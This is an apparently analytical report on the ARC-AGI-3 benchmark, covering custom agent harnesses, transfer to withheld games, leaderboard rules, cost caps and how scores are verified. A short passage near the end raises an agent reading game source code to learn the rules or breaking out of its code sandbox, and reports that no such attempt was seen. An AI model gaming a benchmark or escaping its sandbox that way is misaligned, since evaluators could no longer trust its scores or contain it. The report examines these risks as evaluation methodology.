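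The two published results can't show how common each outcome was. Opus 4.6's average over all 22 unseen games could be anywhere from 4.4%, if it scored 0% on the 20 without published results, to 95.3%, if it scored 100% on them. ARC Prize presumably had all 22 scores when it drew its conclusion and may have had good grounds for it, but readers can't tell from the published figures.

BP35 is also unusually hard, even for people. Fox and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games with PRO-LONG, the Duke team's later harness, when they kept the better of two runs. That average requires a score of at least about 35% on BP35, even if the other 24 scores were perfect. A stronger model with a later version of the harness could make substantial progress in the game, so the 0.0% probably reflects the limits of Opus 4.6 as well as those of the harness.

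Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the full public set with PRO-LONG, which gives a rough idea of how it does across many games with this kind of help. Even if perfect scores on the three original games contributed 12 of those points, the other 22 games would average about 34.5%. All 25 games were public by the time PRO-LONG was published and could have influenced its design, so this isn't a clean test of transfer.

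The all-or-nothing pattern can arise without overfitting, because a general harness may provide something that only some games need. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG's log of past moves helped little in SB26 and CD82, where the rules can mostly be worked out from the current board. It helped much more in games that depend on events many moves back, such as G50T, in which the player creates "ghosts" that repeat earlier paths and has to plan around them.

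### Harnesses that models wrote and revised

Lehmann and Vahdati ran a much larger transfer test, in which the builders were language models:

1. A model built a harness from a minimal set of files, working through the general-purpose coding agent OpenCode. The instructions explained the task and the scoring but suggested no design.
2. The researchers checked that the harness could run and interact with two of the development games. The model could repair a failure up to ten times, and the harness didn't need to reach any particular score.
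3. The harness played the five development games: TR87, VC33, R11L, BP35 and FT09. The model then received its own code back with the scores, costs and recordings of play.
4. The model revised the harness, ran it on the same five games and revised it again.
5. The researchers scored the initial harness and both revisions on the other twenty public games. None of those results reached the model.

They did this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which produced 27 lineages and 2,025 scored games in total. Each lineage consists of an initial harness and its two revisions.

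| Games | Initial harness | After two revisions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five development games | 26.13% | 34.55% | 8.42 |
| Twenty held-out games | 24.54% | 27.34% | 2.80 |

The adaptation gap is 5.62 points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. On average, about a third of the improvement carried over. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for any held-out gain, because the interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35 and so includes zero. The researchers estimate that a study would need 126 lineages, costing about $85,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points.

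The initial harnesses did about equally well on the development and held-out games. The gap opened only when the models began revising their work in response to five particular games. The researchers counted every revision, including those that made things worse, so the gap can't come from picking lucky versions. The instructions also asked the models to use computation economically, and the average cost per held-out game fell from $10.30 to $7.57. But cheaper play should hurt development and held-out games alike, so it doesn't explain the gap either.

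The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. R11L improved by 18.83 points, far more than any other development game, and leaving it out reduces the gap to 3.02 points. Changes on held-out games ranged from a gain of 20.44 points on LP85 to a loss of 15.03 on SB26. The intervals also treat the five development games as fixed, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different five.

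GPT-5.6 Sol improved one of its harnesses in ways that carried over to unseen games. The harness had stopped early on three development games because of its own limit of 100 decisions. Sol raised the limit to 120, improved how the harness presented animations and objects, and added a memory of completed levels. None of these changes depends on the rules of a particular game. The held-out score rose from 29.24% to 53.56%, with almost no change in cost.

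The held-out score of another of Sol's harnesses fell from 43.95% to 21.99% over two revisions. Sol had replaced a continuous chain of responses with separate calls that carried only a short notebook and the latest result. Both harnesses changed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which change caused either result, but the drop is consistent with Sol's lower score when the original official harness discarded its reasoning.

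The models could have kept an earlier version whenever a revision looked doubtful, but they never did. If the researchers had used whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games, the average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, and five lineages would have got worse instead of twelve. They devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test. The result suggests that development scores can help a builder choose between versions even though they exaggerate the improvement.

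### How much scores vary between runs

Lehmann and Vahdati ran one of Sol's finished harnesses ten times on the twenty held-out games. The scores ranged from 43.38% to 55.37%, with a mean of 48.53% and a standard deviation of 3.99 points. The run they had used in the main study scored 53.56%, about 5 points above the mean.

Scores on individual games vary much more than the average over twenty games. The median standard deviation for a single game was 18.78 points, and for SB26 it was 30.76. Most of this variation averages out over twenty games, where the expected standard deviation is about 4.2 points (18.78 divided by the square root of 20), close to the observed value. For an average over two games, the same calculation gives about 13 points.

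This is another reason to be careful with the TR87 and BP35 scores, since ARC Prize doesn't report how many runs they are based on. A rise from 0.0% to 97.1% is too large to be ordinary noise, but in a game where the score depends on whether the model works out one rule, a second run with the same harness might have produced a very different score.

Some of the large changes in the main study held up in repeat runs. From the three high-effort Sol lineages, the researchers chose the harness that had improved most and the one that had declined most, then played the initial and final versions of each three more times. In the new runs, the improved harness gained an average of 30.82 points (interval 9.97 to 51.67), and the other lost an average of 16.57 (interval 4.99 to 28.16). Tuning on a few games can therefore make a harness substantially worse on others.

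### What this implies for harnesses that people write

People directed the development of the public harnesses that score near 100%, so the figure of 5.62 points doesn't apply directly to those harnesses. A human team can make far more than two rounds of changes and look at all 25 public games, so it has more opportunity to fit the harness to them. But people can also reject changes that only patch one game, and may be better than these models at recognising such changes. The study shows how easily a gap can open, but it doesn't measure the gap for any particular human-built system.

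Tycho is the closest comparison, because its builders designated the same five games for development. It scored 100% on each of the other twenty with Claude Opus 5. The harnesses that Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 39.95% on those twenty games after two revisions, at the same reasoning setting. Human-led work on five games can evidently produce a harness that also works well on twenty others.

Those twenty games weren't strictly held out, since Tycho's builders also used them to choose between its four versions. That choice probably raised Tycho's score only a little, as the versions scored within 10 points of one another. A bigger concern is that the public games may have been in a model's training data. This applies to Lehmann and Vahdati's held-out games too, because a model may have been trained on games that the harness builder didn't use.

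### Results on hidden games

Games that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen avoid that problem. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a contest in which developers could work with three public games (LS20, FT09 and VC33) but would be judged on three hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that ARC Prize received twelve entries and ran eight of them on the hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose from the research group Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. In VC33, it made nearly 350 fruitless clicks before it learned what was clickable.

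That is a modest success on new games by a method that learns within each game. The adaptation gap can't be calculated, because ARC Prize didn't publish matching scores for the public games. Three games is also a very small sample, and ARC Prize found that random search could beat some of the preview games too easily.

The 2026 competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, also ranks entries on hidden games. ARC Prize's account of the first milestone prize, which closed on 30 June, gives no scores but reports what some of the builders found. Tufa Labs, which won again with a small open model that writes Python, found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third, found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard results well. His best run came with all the extra components in his framework switched off.

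These remarks fit the idea that elaborate harnesses transfer badly, but they are builders' impressions, not controlled comparisons. The second-placed entry is some evidence against it, because it kept its built-in preference for clicking small, button-like shapes. Knowing what ARC-AGI-3 games tend to look like may well help on the hidden ones.

Entries were scoring far higher by the end of the year. ARC Prize released the final results on 4 December, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Hamza Faisal's article for Paktechstan. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard. Its agent tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. For one of the submissions, Frieder also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which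 rewards successful play.

The competition uses the Private set, so the winning score is good evidence that a system prepared specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on games its builders never saw. The score doesn't show how much the harness contributed, because there is no score for the same model without the harness and competitors could also improve the model. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, not any single component.

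GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points from the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort. This counts as a harness gain on unseen games because ARC Prize measured both scores on the Semi-Private set. But OpenAI designed the adapter's memory features for general use, so the gain is weak evidence of how well a harness would work on unseen games if its builders had spent weeks with the public ones.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

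Other tests of harness tuning also give mixed results. In a summary of related work, Lehmann and Vahdati describe a study called SEAGym, in which a system completed 39 of 40 planned updates to its harness but its success rate on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. In another study, harnesses tuned for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, showed little average gain on held-out tasks, while a harness that adapted *during* each ARC-AGI-3 game improved substantially.

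A method called RRSI did achieve gains on held-out tasks over 20 to 40 rounds of changes. It limits how much each round can alter and accepts a new version only if the improvement is large enough given the noise and cost. The models in Lehmann and Vahdati's study had no such rule and changed at least 84 lines of code in every revision. This may partly explain why the results disagree, though the studies also used different tasks and models.

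One of ARC Prize's arguments against custom harnesses is that they don't help in other domains. Fox and colleagues tested PRO-LONG's main idea, a complete searchable log, in the dungeon game NetHack. Each agent played five times in a row, either with a log that carried over between attempts or without one. Both versions received the same advice about NetHack and could save their own notes. With GPT-5.6, the average best score after five attempts was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With Kimi K3, it was 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

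The searchable log is useful outside ARC-AGI-3, but the PRO-LONG prompt for the ARC games also includes a hint that isn't, which tells the model that most games have a step limit or timer. Fox and colleagues gave their comparison agent the same hint, so it doesn't explain the 18 points that the log added on the public games, but it could have raised both agents' scores.

### The missing test

No one appears to have published a score on withheld games for any of the custom harnesses that score near 100% on the public games. The ARC Prize community leaderboard lists only self-reported public scores for ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues also label their results in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* as self-reported public scores. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG but published no score, and the only game it named from that run, TU93, is public.

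Astra would be a poor choice for the test anyway, because it already scores close to 100% on the Semi-Private set with the Provider Adapter, which leaves almost no room for a custom harness to help. GPT-5.6 Sol would be more informative. It has scores on both sets with the original official harness, including 7.8% on the Semi-Private set, and it scores 100% on the public set with Tycho. Nobody has published its Semi-Private score with Tycho. If the gain from Tycho carries over to unseen games, that score should be well above 7.8%, and close to 100% if almost all of the gain does.

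Tycho's public run with Sol cost $4,880. At the same average cost per game, the 55 Semi-Private games would cost about $10,700, although harder games would probably cost more. ARC Prize paid more than $10,700 for each of its twelve Astra runs.

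## What the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboards allow, and the argument for it

ARC Prize publishes ARC-AGI-3 results in three places, each with its own rules: the Verified leaderboard, the Community leaderboard and the Kaggle competition. Outside the Kaggle competition, a harness can get a score on withheld games only if ARC Prize agrees to run it, and ARC Prize reserves nearly all of those runs for commercial models without custom software.

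### What each venue admits

The Verified leaderboard is the official one. ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and its policy requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month in gross revenue. ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many customers has to make its model good at many things, which should discourage it from specialising in one benchmark. ARC Prize leaves optional tools off and rules out web search in particular because a search could leak the withheld games. Each ARC-AGI-3 result should carry the name of the harness that produced it.

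Outside builders have a limited way onto the same leaderboard. ARC Prize's board can pick an exceptional open-source entry from the Community leaderboard to be run on the Semi-Private games. The entry may use commercial models over the internet, as long as ARC Prize can sign up for them too. It has to start from a single Kaggle notebook, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for a new high score that it reproduces.

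These rules explicitly cover ARC-AGI-3, so a result from a custom harness could appear on a leaderboard that, according to the technical report, "will not use a harness". ARC Prize doesn't explain how to reconcile the rules with the report. In November 2026, the Community leaderboard showed no verified ARC-AGI-3 result, so the conflict was still theoretical.

The Community leaderboard is open to anyone. In its June instructions to contributors, ARC Prize asked for a general-purpose method, public code that produces the results, and at least one new idea. "General-purpose" is a looser standard here than on the Verified leaderboard. A method qualifies if it could plausibly work on unseen games, so a harness full of general advice about ARC-AGI-3 games can qualify.

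In June, ARC Prize described this leaderboard as a showcase of methods, not a ranking. It collected self-reported scores but kept them off the website because it had no reliable way to check them. By November, it was displaying those scores next to each entry, along with costs. ARC Prize still warns on the page that the scores are unverified, but showing them in a column, with several at or near 100%, encourages the comparisons it tried to avoid in its June instructions.

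In the Kaggle competition, entrants supply both the model and the harness. ARC Prize cuts off internet access during the test, which rules out models that run on their providers' servers, such as GPT and Claude. Before they receive an official score on the private games, entrants must publish their own code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Any code they borrow must also be open source.

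Competitors also have to fit everything onto the hardware that Kaggle provides. ARC Prize's starter kit offers a CPU or one of three GPU options, the most powerful of which Kaggle reserves for ARC-AGI-3. The three winners of the June milestone prize therefore ran small open models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma-4-31B, inside their own harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, $700,000 of the $850,000 in prizes is reserved for the first eligible agent to score 100%. The winning score of 72.56% fell well short. Under the rules, an unclaimed grand prize carries over to the next annual competition.

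| | Verified leaderboard | Community leaderboard | Kaggle competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Models that ARC Prize selects, plus a few open-source systems | Anyone with a general-purpose, open and new method | Anyone with an open-source system that runs offline |
| Custom harness | Not for commercial models | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tools | Off by default | Allowed | Allowed, without internet |
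| Games | Semi-Private | Public Demo | Private |
| Spending limit | $10,000 per run | None stated; one entry cost $18,000 | Set by Kaggle's hardware |

### From "no harness" to two harnesses

Under the original conditions in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* report, the official leaderboard would use no harness and give every model the same five-sentence prompt. The report also states that "Models will not be given tools". These conditions were meant to compare all models on the same terms. ARC Prize's documentation calls its test software a "benchmarking harness", so the rule against harnesses was aimed at custom ones rather than all software around the model.

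For several months, the leaderboards showed no harness labels. When Claude Opus 5 set a record on 24 July, ARC Prize labelled its score only with the reasoning effort used. Five days later, OpenAI published its objection to the official software, and Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that every customer could use.

In September, ARC Prize introduced the two conditions it used for GPT-6 Astra. It describes the Standard harness as a "minimal, provider-neutral interface" and the Provider Adapter as a way for a model to use the memory features "its provider designed for it". It also wrote that it "will report both" results from then on, but in its testing policy it writes only that it "may report" results under the two conditions. A model can therefore appear with just one of the two scores under the policy.

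As under the March rule, ARC Prize gives models no advice about the games, leaves tools off and keeps custom harnesses out of its tests of commercial models. The important change is that the September conditions allow software outside the model if the provider built it for general use, whereas the March wording excluded any harness.

### ARC Prize's argument

The case for excluding custom harnesses comes mainly from the *ARC-AGI-3* report. It can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion:

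1. General intelligence is the ability to handle problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for.
2. A custom harness contains the intelligence of the people who designed it.
3. The gains from such a harness don't carry over to unseen games, and still less to other kinds of task.
4. People solve the games on first contact, without training, advice on strategy or outside tools.
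5. The official score is supposed to show the public how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, so it should exclude custom harnesses.

The definition of general intelligence is open to dispute, but it fits ARC Prize's stated purpose for the leaderboard. Someone who wants to know which agent will do a job well needs a different test. ARC Prize accepts this, calling better harnesses "economically valuable", and it set up the Community leaderboard for them.

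A more serious problem is that the definition excludes special training as well as special software, but ARC Prize can inspect only the software. The revenue requirement is meant to help, but it is a weak safeguard. Training on extra puzzle games needn't make a model worse for paying customers, so companies have little commercial reason to avoid it. Google's revenue is far above the threshold, yet ARC Prize's evidence of training on its earlier benchmarks came from a Google model.

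### Is any harness neutral?

OpenAI objected that evaluations usually measure choices about settings, software and prompts as well as the model. It added that ARC-AGI-3 wasn't the first public benchmark on which its models had scored surprisingly low because a generic harness dropped their reasoning. By this account, ARC Prize's simple harness still influenced the scores, because it suited some models better than others.

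This is a good objection to the phrase "no harness", but it doesn't show that all harnesses are equally suspect. ARC Prize can admit that its own interface is a harness and still have a reason to exclude one that contains advice about the games.

The objection is stronger against the premise about the designer's intelligence, which ARC Prize first stated so broadly that it covered even a person's choice of tools. People also chose how OpenAI's compaction works and designed the training of every model on the leaderboard, so human design can't be what disqualifies a system.

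Chollet gave a better version of the premise in his July reply. According to The Decoder, he asked whether the settings had been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and whether they were available to everyone. Under this test, the problem is special preparation, as the definition of general intelligence requires. The test also explains why ARC Prize could accept the Provider Adapter without opening the official leaderboard to every harness. TNW points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, but it also stresses that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system".

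### Wouldn't hidden games catch overfitting anyway?

In a forum thread about Symbolica's launch-day score, the commenter falcor84 disagreed with the ban on harnesses. They argued that an overfitted harness should do badly on the hidden games, so there is no need to exclude it beforehand.

ARC Prize's premise that gains from custom harnesses don't carry over to unseen games supports this objection. If the premise is true, a run on the Semi-Private set will show the gains disappearing, and the ban adds nothing. If it is false, it can't justify the ban. The published evidence is mixed, so the gains probably carry over for some harnesses and not for others.

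ARC Prize also worried about harnesses that would succeed on the private games. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that Knoop wanted to prevent labs from recording the public games, putting the patterns they found into a prompt, and using that prompt to do better on the private games. This worry makes sense only if knowledge from the public games could help on other games.

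ARC Prize's better reply is that hidden games catch only task-specific overfitting. A harness full of good general advice about ARC-AGI-3 could score well on every hidden game and still give a misleading picture of how its model handles unfamiliar problems. The argument for exclusion therefore has to be based on special preparation, and ARC Prize could drop the claim that harness gains don't transfer without weakening that argument much.

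ARC Prize also says it can't verify every submission because of the cost, the size of its team and the need to limit exposure of the withheld games. These are good reasons to limit the number of harnesses it tests, but they don't justify testing none. A handful of runs on the Semi-Private games would provide good evidence of whether the systems that score near 100% on the public games also do well on withheld ones.

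On Kaggle, ARC Prize already uses hidden games in the way falcor84 proposed. Entrants can tune their harnesses to ARC-AGI-3 freely, and they are ranked by how they do on games they haven't seen. The offline rule removes most of the leak problem. ARC Prize isn't being inconsistent, because the competition has a different purpose, to encourage open research. But the competition shows that custom harnesses and hidden games can be combined, and since September the official leaderboard has had labels that could keep such results separate.

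### Tools on either side of the interface

The rule against tools stops at the provider's interface, so a tester may not supply a Python interpreter, but the provider may run one unseen. ARC Prize can't enforce a stricter rule because it sees only the service's inputs and outputs. In the *ARC-AGI-3* report, it also expects good harness ideas to move into commercial models, which suggests a more principled defense of the rule. A tool that a company provides to all its customers wasn't built for this benchmark, so where a tool runs is a rough sign of what it was made for.

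That reply doesn't explain how ARC Prize treats tools that customers can switch on. A general code interpreter offered to every customer would satisfy both of Chollet's July conditions, just as compaction does. Yet ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default and turns compaction on in the Provider Adapter, so the rule about special preparation can't account for the difference.

The comparison with people can explain why the rules treat retained reasoning differently from a code interpreter. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, much as a model with retained reasoning can, but they had no code interpreter, which ARC Prize pointed out when it tested Astra in PRO-LONG. ARC Prize doesn't state the distinction in these terms, but this is the most coherent reading of its rules.

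The reading isn't perfect, because the notes in the Standard harness work much like a scratch pad, which the testers didn't have. The notes are easier to justify as a replacement for memory, since a model that could carry no information forward would have to start again at every move.

The rule also gives companies an incentive to hide tools. Code execution offered as an option is switched off for the test, but a provider that runs the same interpreter automatically for every request keeps the benefit, and ARC Prize may never know.

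### How alike were the tests for people and models?

When it released the human data in April, ARC Prize wrote: "Humans and AI received identical information. Neither had an informational advantage." As evidence, it noted that both got the same prompt and learned which actions were available, and that neither knew it was an ARC Prize test.

Those facts cover only what each player knew at the start. Fifty moves later, a tester could still remember earlier plans, but a model in the original software had lost its private ones.

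In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't address whether the test treats models and people equally. A capable enough system could pass a test that is still harder for models than for the people who set the baseline. ARC Prize answered the objection more effectively by publishing a second score, with the provider's memory features, than by defending the first.

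Another difference, which has attracted less attention, favoured the human testers. Most of the human data doesn't fit ARC Prize's comparison of an acceptable model to a first-time visitor. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, participants got through about nine games in a session, and at most 486 of the 2,893 recorded attempts (about 17%) can have been a person's first. In most of the others, the player had already learned from earlier games that the opening level is a gentle introduction and later levels add to it.

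A model in the Standard harness keeps its notes during a game but not between games, so it doesn't get the practice that people get from playing several games in a session. Models have a different advantage, because their training data describes a vast number of games, and it's unclear which advantage matters more. If ARC Prize kept records of the order of play, it could measure the practice effect by comparing people who played a game early in their session with people who played the same game late.

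The completed games show that people can solve them without outside help, but the points above weaken the step from that premise to the conclusion. People had no custom harness, but they did have continuous memory and, in most cases, some experience of similar games. Excluding harnesses that contain strategies keeps the comparison fair, but it becomes less fair if the rules exclude basic memory too.

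### The $10,000 cap

ARC Prize presented its spending cap as a way to protect the benchmark. As TBPN Digest described it at launch, a limit of $10,000 per verification run would stop labs from overwhelming the test with computing power. ARC Prize's current wording is "No single semi-private evaluation run can exceed this amount."

All twelve of Astra's published runs exceeded it, costing between $17,332 and $49,791 each and about $358,500 in total. The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard page also has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. A June copy of the page has the same note. ARC Prize has since revised the surrounding text to explain the two harnesses but left the note unchanged.

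ARC Prize hasn't published an explanation, and none of the obvious ones is fully satisfactory.

ARC Prize may apply the cap to what it actually pays. It accepts free credits from AI companies but calculates published costs at retail prices, so a run listed at $26,098 could have cost it far less, or nothing. That would also explain how a small nonprofit could afford twelve such runs. But ARC Prize doesn't say that OpenAI supplied credits for Astra, and the policy makes no exception for credits. A cap on actual spending would protect ARC Prize's budget without limiting how much computing power a lab could use.

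ARC Prize presents the published costs as Semi-Private costs, but they might also include the public games. Even then, if all 80 games cost the same on average, the Semi-Private share of the cheapest run would be about $11,900.

The most likely explanation is that the rule is out of date. The official launch run of Opus 4.6 reportedly cost $8,900, already close to the $10,000 limit. In April, ARC Prize wrote in the *ARC-AGI-3* report that testing a model that reasons at length on the full set would cost tens of thousands of dollars. It addressed this with the five-fold action limit rather than by stopping runs at $10,000. The policy lets ARC Prize change its selection criteria at any time, which may cover the exceptions, but someone reading the rules would still not expect to find Astra's results.

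Strict enforcement would have lowered the scores sharply. ARC Prize marks tasks as incorrect when a model fails to produce complete results. If it had treated runs that hit the cap the same way, Astra's best result would have fallen from 99.9% to about 53%, and its best Standard result from 62.7% to about 24%, assuming every game cost the same and earned the same score. The benchmark would then have measured the model's price as well as its ability to learn.

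Exceeding the cap doesn't seem to have improved Astra's score. Its most expensive run scored 35.2%, and its cheapest scored 98.6%. Cost still matters when comparing Astra with people, because ARC Prize wants the leaderboard to show efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize estimates that it paid human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra's runs cost roughly $315 to $905 per game, or about 25 to 70 times as much.

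The cap matters more in practice for outside builders, whose submissions have to stay within $10,000. Tycho with GPT-5.6 Sol would narrowly fail to qualify, at an estimated $10,700 for the Semi-Private games. With Claude Opus 5, the same calculation gives about $6,600, which would fit under the cap. If ARC Prize enforces the limit for builders but not for the commercial models it selects, it should say so in the policy.

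## How scores are checked, and what the checks miss

ARC Prize runs the official test itself, so a company can't make up a score for its model. Under its testing policy, the checks on commercial models are mostly meant to stop companies from learning the withheld games, and outside builders who want a verified score also have to hand over their code. Most of the checks are better at catching a harness that cheats than a model its developer has specially prepared for the test.

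### Keeping the withheld games secret

The most important check is to test on games that nobody outside has seen, which makes stored answers to the public games useless. But to test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the Semi-Private games to the provider's servers, where the provider could save them and later train on them. ARC Prize therefore requires a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the provider promises not to keep the games.

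This requirement has stopped at least one test. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its terms allowed it to keep all traffic for 30 days to defend against misuse. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a later arrangement that Anthropic presents as equivalent to zero retention. ARC Prize has since listed a score for Claude Fable 5.2, so it and Anthropic presumably agreed on terms.

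ARC Prize can't inspect a provider's servers, so it has to trust the provider to keep the agreement. Each run also sends the games to the provider again. The twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra alone included 660 plays of withheld games. ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time" and plans to replace the benchmark roughly once a year, before too much leaks.

### Checking an outside builder's harness

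When ARC Prize agrees to verify an outside submission, it reads the code to check that the submission follows the rules, doesn't log sensitive information and doesn't contact unknown services. This protects the withheld games as well as the score, since a harness could otherwise send a copy of each game to the harness's developer.

ARC Prize opens the builder's Kaggle notebook, swaps in the withheld games and starts the run with one click. The builder has to automate all the setup, including that of any rented computers. The builder therefore can't step in when the agent gets stuck, or run the agent ten times and report the best result.

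Neither step reveals much about how a model was trained, and ARC Prize doesn't limit the computing power or money spent on training. A model trained on games similar to the benchmark's could therefore pass the audit. The procedure is also untested on this benchmark, as ARC Prize had not listed a verified ARC-AGI-3 result for any community harness by November 2026.

### What replays and scorecards show

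ARC Prize publishes replays so that anyone can watch a model's moves. Viewers can spot a harness that plays suspiciously well from the first move, and researchers can use the replays to help work out why a model failed. But according to a page on *ARC-AGI-3* from Stanford's AIMS Lab, ARC Prize releases game-by-game results only for the 25 public games and gives a single overall score for the withheld ones. Outsiders can therefore inspect play only on the public games and have to trust ARC Prize on the withheld ones, which alone count towards the official score.

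Replays may also leave out some of the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains that the test software trims long replies and reasoning to fit a 16 KB limit before uploading them. The full replies stay in recordings on the tester's computer.

A scorecard is the server's record of a run. It stops builders who report their own results from claiming a score that their agent's moves didn't earn, but it doesn't record where the agent's knowledge came from. Bedi describes a 100% score on the public games as verified by an official scorecard, but Agno discloses that the agent had reused lessons from earlier runs. A program that replays human moves could earn an equally valid scorecard.

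An agent that can run code might also find a game's source code and read the rules there. When Astra played through the PRO-LONG harness, ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment for running its code. Checking for this requires access to the agent's commands as well as its moves.

### The academic panel and the penalties

ARC Prize announced an independent academic panel in November 2025, the same day it announced donations from five AI companies. The panel was meant to audit the testing method and reassure readers that donors couldn't influence results. It started with four members, and the current policy names three of them: Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra.

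Under the policy, the panel reviews the general approach but not each result, so it could object to a bad rule but probably wouldn't notice a mistake in one model's run. ARC Prize has other safeguards against favouritism. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it, and sponsors can't delay or withhold results.

If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted its evaluation sets or manipulated a result, it can investigate, remove the result, announce that it was invalid and ban them from future tests. It promises to be open about the outcome. It doesn't appear to have announced any such removals, which could mean that nobody has cheated or that the checks haven't caught anyone.

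### The 15-point rule

For outside submissions, ARC Prize also compares the public score P with the Semi-Private score S. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score only if the two are in "good agreement", which it defines as

|P − S| ≤ 15 percentage points

This limit is strict for high scores and very loose for low ones.

| Public score | Lowest Semi-Private score that passes | Share of the public score that can disappear |
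|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 15% |
| 50% | 35% | 30% |
| 30% | 15% | 50% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% |

A harness that scores 15% on public games and 0% on withheld ones passes the check, even though nothing carried over. Each game is worth 4 points, so a harness with complete answers to three public games could gain up to 12 points from them and still pass without improving on unseen games.

A low-scoring harness gains little by passing, because the official leaderboard shows only its Semi-Private score. The rule can do more harm when scores are high. Under the rule as written, ARC Prize would reject a harness that scored 100% on public games and 80% on withheld ones, even though the 80% would be valuable evidence that a custom harness can carry over to unseen games.

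A harness can also fail by chance. Suppose it wins half of all games perfectly and scores nothing on the others. If ARC Prize had drawn both sets at random from equally hard games, the standard deviation of the difference between its two scores would be

50 × √(1/25 + 1/55) ≈ 12 points

Even without overfitting, the difference would then exceed 15 points about one time in five. This is the worst case, because real scores are less all-or-nothing.

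The equivalent rule for ARC-AGI-2 allows a difference of only 3 points, which is close to the noise between repeated runs of the same system. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports 27 runs of systems built on a small model, using the Semi-Private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, and one system's scores ranged from 27.78% to 34.44% over five runs. If public scores vary as much, a system with the same true ability on the public and Semi-Private sets would break the 3-point rule about a quarter of the time. On ARC-AGI-3, noise between runs alone should rarely produce a 15-point difference.

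A better test would compare gains instead of scores, as the harness adaptation gap does, measuring the gain on each set from the same model's score in the Standard harness. This would work whichever set was harder, but ARC Prize would need two extra scores. It already has the Semi-Private one for many commercial models.

### Are the public games easier or harder?

ARC Prize has published opposite claims about the relative difficulty of the public games. The April version of its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, calls the public set "materially easier than the private set". By late November, its testing policy stated that the public games were harder and that ARC Prize expected higher scores on the Semi-Private set. The policy gives no date or reason for the change, and ARC Prize doesn't seem to have explained it elsewhere.

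The published scores weakly support the technical report. With the original official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 also did better on the public games. But with so few games, Sol's 5.5-point gap could easily come from which games suited it. Sol may also have seen material about the public games in training, which would raise its public score even if those games were no easier.

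ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes a similar problem with the first benchmark. The foundation had intended its evaluation sets to be equally hard, but the public one seemed easier. It suggested small samples, contamination, overfitting and poor calibration as possible causes, but couldn't tell which was responsible.

The new statement in the policy may be a drafting mistake. Or ARC Prize may have seen stronger models do better on the withheld games, since it ran Astra on both sets but published overall scores for only one. If so, releasing its scores on the public games would confirm this.

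ARC Prize looks for leaks by tracking the gap between public and Semi-Private scores over time, and it treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the Semi-Private games have leaked. This makes sense if public scores start out higher, because a leak would raise the Semi-Private scores towards them. But if Semi-Private scores start out higher, according to the current policy, a leak would widen the gap. The method also stops working once models score close to 100% on both sets, because the gap then closes whether or not the games have leaked.

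### What a single run can establish

ARC Prize bases each official score on a single run. Repeating runs would be expensive and expose the withheld games more often. Using one run also prevents a company from asking for several attempts and keeping the best.

Lehmann and Vahdati measured a standard deviation of 3.99 points for one harness over twenty public games, which is the best available guide to the uncertainty. If scores on the withheld games vary as much, the standard deviation over 55 games would be about 2.4 points. Two single runs would then have to differ by about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

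By that standard, Astra's Standard scores at "max" (62.7%) and "xhigh" (59.3%) reasoning effort are too close to rank. The gap between "max" and "high" (54.8%) is probably real, and the 36-point gain from the Provider Adapter at "max" is certainly real.

This is only a rough guide, because the variation between runs depends on the system and on how high it scores. *VISTA* (2026) reports three runs of another harness on the 25 public games, using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with scores of 99.00%, 98.90% and 99.23% and a standard deviation of 0.17 points. Scores have little room to vary when a system wins almost every game or almost none, so systems in the middle are the least predictable.

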